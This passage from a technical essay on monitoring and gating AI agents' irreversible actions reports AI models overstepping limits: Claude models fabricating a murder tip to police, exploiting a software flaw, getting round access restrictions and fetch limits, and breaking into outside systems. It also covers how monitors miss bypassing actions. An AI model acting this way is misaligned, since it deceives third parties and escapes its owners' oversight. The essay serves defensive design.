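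If the monitor receives fewer than k reports of an event, it can conclude only that the event happened fewer than k + l times. With k = 1 and l = 2, receiving no reports of deletions means only that there were fewer than three. So the monitor can't confirm a frame condition such as "the agent deleted nothing else" over a channel that might have corrupted even one relevant report. It would need other evidence, such as a fresh list of the volumes.

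A gate should also require proof that an irreversible action is safe, so that a lost report blocks the action. Ferguson and colleagues follow the usual practice of monitoring for unsafe states, so their monitor intervenes when the reports prove that something is wrong. A gate that worked this way would allow the action whenever the evidence was inconclusive.

Earlier work dealt with monitors that must give verdicts while some reports are still missing. In the usual three-valued scheme, "undecided" means that the verdict depends on what happens next. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) explains why this isn't enough for systems spread over several machines. If one machine is temporarily unreachable, the monitor can't learn what that machine did during that time, so the past is uncertain too. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over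 Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a method for this problem that also uses three values and remains sound when messages are late or missing. The prototype processed hundreds of events per second, which would be enough for most agents.

With an unreliable channel, "condition met" means that the condition is true in every history that fits both the reports and the assumed faults. The assumption about faults is hard to justify for an agent. An engineer can measure how often a sensor drops readings, but has little basis for assuming that another company's service will misreport at most two events. An attacker who controls the channel could misreport every event.

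### The false police tip

A monitor can also have an accurate record that nobody checks in time. In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On 18 July it reached a website where the public can send Philadelphia police tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

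According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

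The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. In the Philadelphia case, a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control limited the impact, much as a backup that its owner didn't know about allowed PocketOS to recover its data.

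According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news article that quotes the company's report, the model's instructions barred it from opening or signing in to accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, so a gate that enforced them literally would probably have let the tip through and reported that every condition was met. A better view of the model's actions would not have helped, because the gap was in the contract.

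Late discovery matters because many remedies have a time limit. Railway keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, which would not have helped an owner who learned of a deletion after 72 days. Correcting a false message also helps less once people have acted on it.

Finding the right records can be hard even for the company that holds them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, so the fourth case, from January, wasn't discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan selected. Claude found the same four cases and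 no others as serious. An owner who has full logs but hasn't searched them therefore can't conclude that a condition held just because no incidents are known.

### Other people's systems and minds

Once a request reaches someone else's system, the agent's owner usually learns only what that system reports. A program could have confirmed that the police website accepted the form, but not whether a detective read the tip, believed it and spent a day on it. Here, "condition met" means only that the request had the agreed form and the recipient's system reported the expected result. The monitor can't check what people do afterwards, which is also why disclosure counts as irreversible.

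Some harm involves no action by the agent. Suppose an engineer asks an agent whether anyone still uses volume v, the agent wrongly answers no, and the engineer deletes the volume. A gate on the agent's tool calls would have nothing to block. Taneja and Weber (2026), who built a gate for their company Pheo, concede in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that a gate that reads actions "does not see harm that never becomes one". Hempel and colleagues likewise leave harm from the agent's replies outside the scope of KAIROS.

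In the volume example, a deletion command that fails when the volume is in use would still prevent the loss, because the check applies to the engineer as well as the agent. No such check helps when the harm comes from what someone believes, as when a customer stops taking a medicine because of something an agent wrote.

### Isolation and its assumptions

The most direct remedy for actions that bypass the gate is to run the agent in an isolated environment whose only exits lead through the monitor. Security engineers call this complete mediation. In KAIROS, which puts the monitor at the boundary of a virtual machine, Hempel and colleagues derive three guarantees from it: every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no refused effect is ever visible outside. These hold even if the agent is fully under an attacker's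 control, and even if the monitor makes bad decisions about what to release. But they depend on three assumptions:

- The monitored channels are the only ones that lead outside.
- The company that runs the language model doesn't collude with the attacker. The agent has to exchange text with that company, and KAIROS treats this connection as internal. Running the model inside the isolated environment would make the assumption unnecessary.
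- The host machine and the monitor are trustworthy and work correctly.

Hempel and colleagues also exclude attacks that break out of the isolation, and covert channels, which are hidden ways of passing information through permitted behaviour.

The first assumption is the one that failed in the four break-ins. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a later review of recent internal tests. Among tests run inside the company's sandbox tooling, the review found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox's boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. So in practice, mistakes in setting up the isolation may be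 a bigger danger than flaws in the isolation software.

A harness can test for some of these mistakes. Before each experiment, Toyoda and colleagues attempted an action that the control was supposed to block, and they continued only if the control blocked it and recorded the denial. A harness could also try to reach an outside address at the start of every session and stop if the connection succeeds. This test takes little effort, but it covers only the connections that somebody thought to try.

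Running the isolation also adds little delay, with KAIROS adding about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. For an open-ended agent, losing access is a bigger drawback than the delay. In its October report, Anthropic said that it had turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. A laboratory can run tests without live access, but an agent needs it to compare suppliers and place an order for a customer.

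Once the owner opens a connection for such a task, the isolation no longer limits what happens at the other end, so much depends on what the monitor allows through. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a security test, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. The test was a hacking challenge with the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

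### Refusals and limits

An owner could instead forbid any action whose effects nobody can observe. A rule against submitting forms on unfamiliar websites would have stopped the false tip, but it would also stop an agent from booking a restaurant, requesting a quote or reporting a fault to a supplier. Taken literally, a ban on actions with unobservable effects would forbid all email, because the sender can't observe what a reader does with a message. The owner has to decide how far the agent's responsibility extends, for example to an email's delivery but not to the reader's response, and accept the risk beyond that point.

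Broad refusals also make people more likely to switch the gate off. Taneja and Weber argue that an operator who does so is less protected than one who never installed it.

Limits on amount and reach are less restrictive, because they let the agent act without anyone observing the full effect. If an agent can take at most r actions a day, each action can do at most m dollars of damage, and the owner needs up to D days to notice a problem, the damage before discovery is at most

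r × D × m

An agent that makes one payment a day of no more than $50 can lose up to $3,600 if nobody notices for 72 days. Shortening the time to discovery reduces this maximum loss as much as lowering the payment limit by the same proportion. If the owner checked the account every week, the agent could lose at most $350 before anyone noticed.

A spending limit in the harness covers only payments that pass through the harness, but a limit that the bank places on the agent's card covers every payment with that card. An email provider's cap on recipients and a hosting company's token that works only for staging also apply whatever route the request takes. Such limits are among the few protections that work against actions that bypass the gate. They don't help if the agent finds another credential, as one did at PocketOS.

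Limits are hard to set for an open-ended agent because its tasks vary in size. A $50 limit is enough for office supplies but blocks a flight purchase, and a limit high enough for the flight would let the agent waste a lot of money on office supplies. Limits also can't usefully bound some harms. A single message can disclose a trade secret, and even a limit of one form a day would have let the false tip through.

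### Assumptions in the contract

Assume-guarantee contracts, such as those Xiao and colleagues use in ContrAgent, can make explicit how a verdict depends on the outside world. For the volume contract, the assumptions might be that the hosting company's list of attached services is complete, that the list is less than a minute old, and that nobody will attach another service before the deletion. "Condition met" then means "condition met if these three things are true". The list's timestamp shows its age, and the company can lock the volume to prevent new attachments, but whether the list is complete remains a matter of trust.

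Writing the assumptions down also lets a reviewer question them. The web test that produced the false tip relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that submitting a form on a randomly chosen page affects nobody. Anyone who had read that assumption in a contract would probably have objected.

Some assumptions can be monitored. After the break-ins, Anthropic deployed a classifier that detects when models aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly get internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping is the right response for irreversible actions. In ContrAgent's scheme, when a contract's assumption fails, the contract becomes IDLE and stops restricting the agent. A gate on deletions should treat IDLE as a reason to block.

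For an open-ended agent, somebody has to write these assumptions for every new service. A language model could draft them, but it would usually work from the service's documentation, which may not mention the important ones. A gate that blocks whenever it can't confirm an assumption will block most actions on unfamiliar websites.

### Independent sensors

A separate source of evidence can reveal effects the monitor missed. Toyoda and colleagues check a control's log against a kernel sensor's record. If the sensor recorded an effect but the control logged no decision about it, the action bypassed the control. If the control logged a block, they check that the blocked action's effect is absent from the sensor's record. An agent's owner can similarly compare the payments in the agent's trace with the bank statement. Both comparisons happen after the effect, so they mainly help people discover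 it sooner.

Two imperfect sensors can also establish facts that neither can establish alone. In an example that follows from a theorem by Ferguson and colleagues, two channels each report that an agent ran a check, received approval, and then deleted a volume. One channel may have swapped two neighbouring reports, and the other may have corrupted one. Neither channel alone proves that the check came before the approval. Together they do, because if the first channel had swapped those two events, the second would have had to corrupt both reports, and it can corrupt only one. The third report is still uncertain, because the first channel may have swapped the deletion with a later event and the second may have misreported that event as the deletion.

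The argument works only if the limits on each channel's errors hold at the same time. Two logs that copy their data from the harness aren't independent, because one harness fault can make both wrong in the same way. A bank statement is better evidence about payments, since the bank produces it from its own records.

Independent sensors also cost money and reduce privacy. Someone has to give the monitor access to the bank account, the mail server and the hosting company's logs, which makes the monitor an attractive target for attackers. Someone then has to match the records to the agent's actions, and a kernel sensor's records include everything else the machine was doing. An open-ended agent will still reach places where its owner has no sensor. For example, only the police could check the police website's records, and they had no reason to look for a tip from an AI model.

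Agents could easily identify themselves in whatever they submit and give an address for complaints. The police objected that the tip presented fabricated information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a murder. A label would have shown that it came from an AI agent, and anyone who read the tip could have used the address to tell Anthropic about it. But some websites would block labelled agents, and an agent that ignores other instructions may also leave out the label, so the harness would have to add it.
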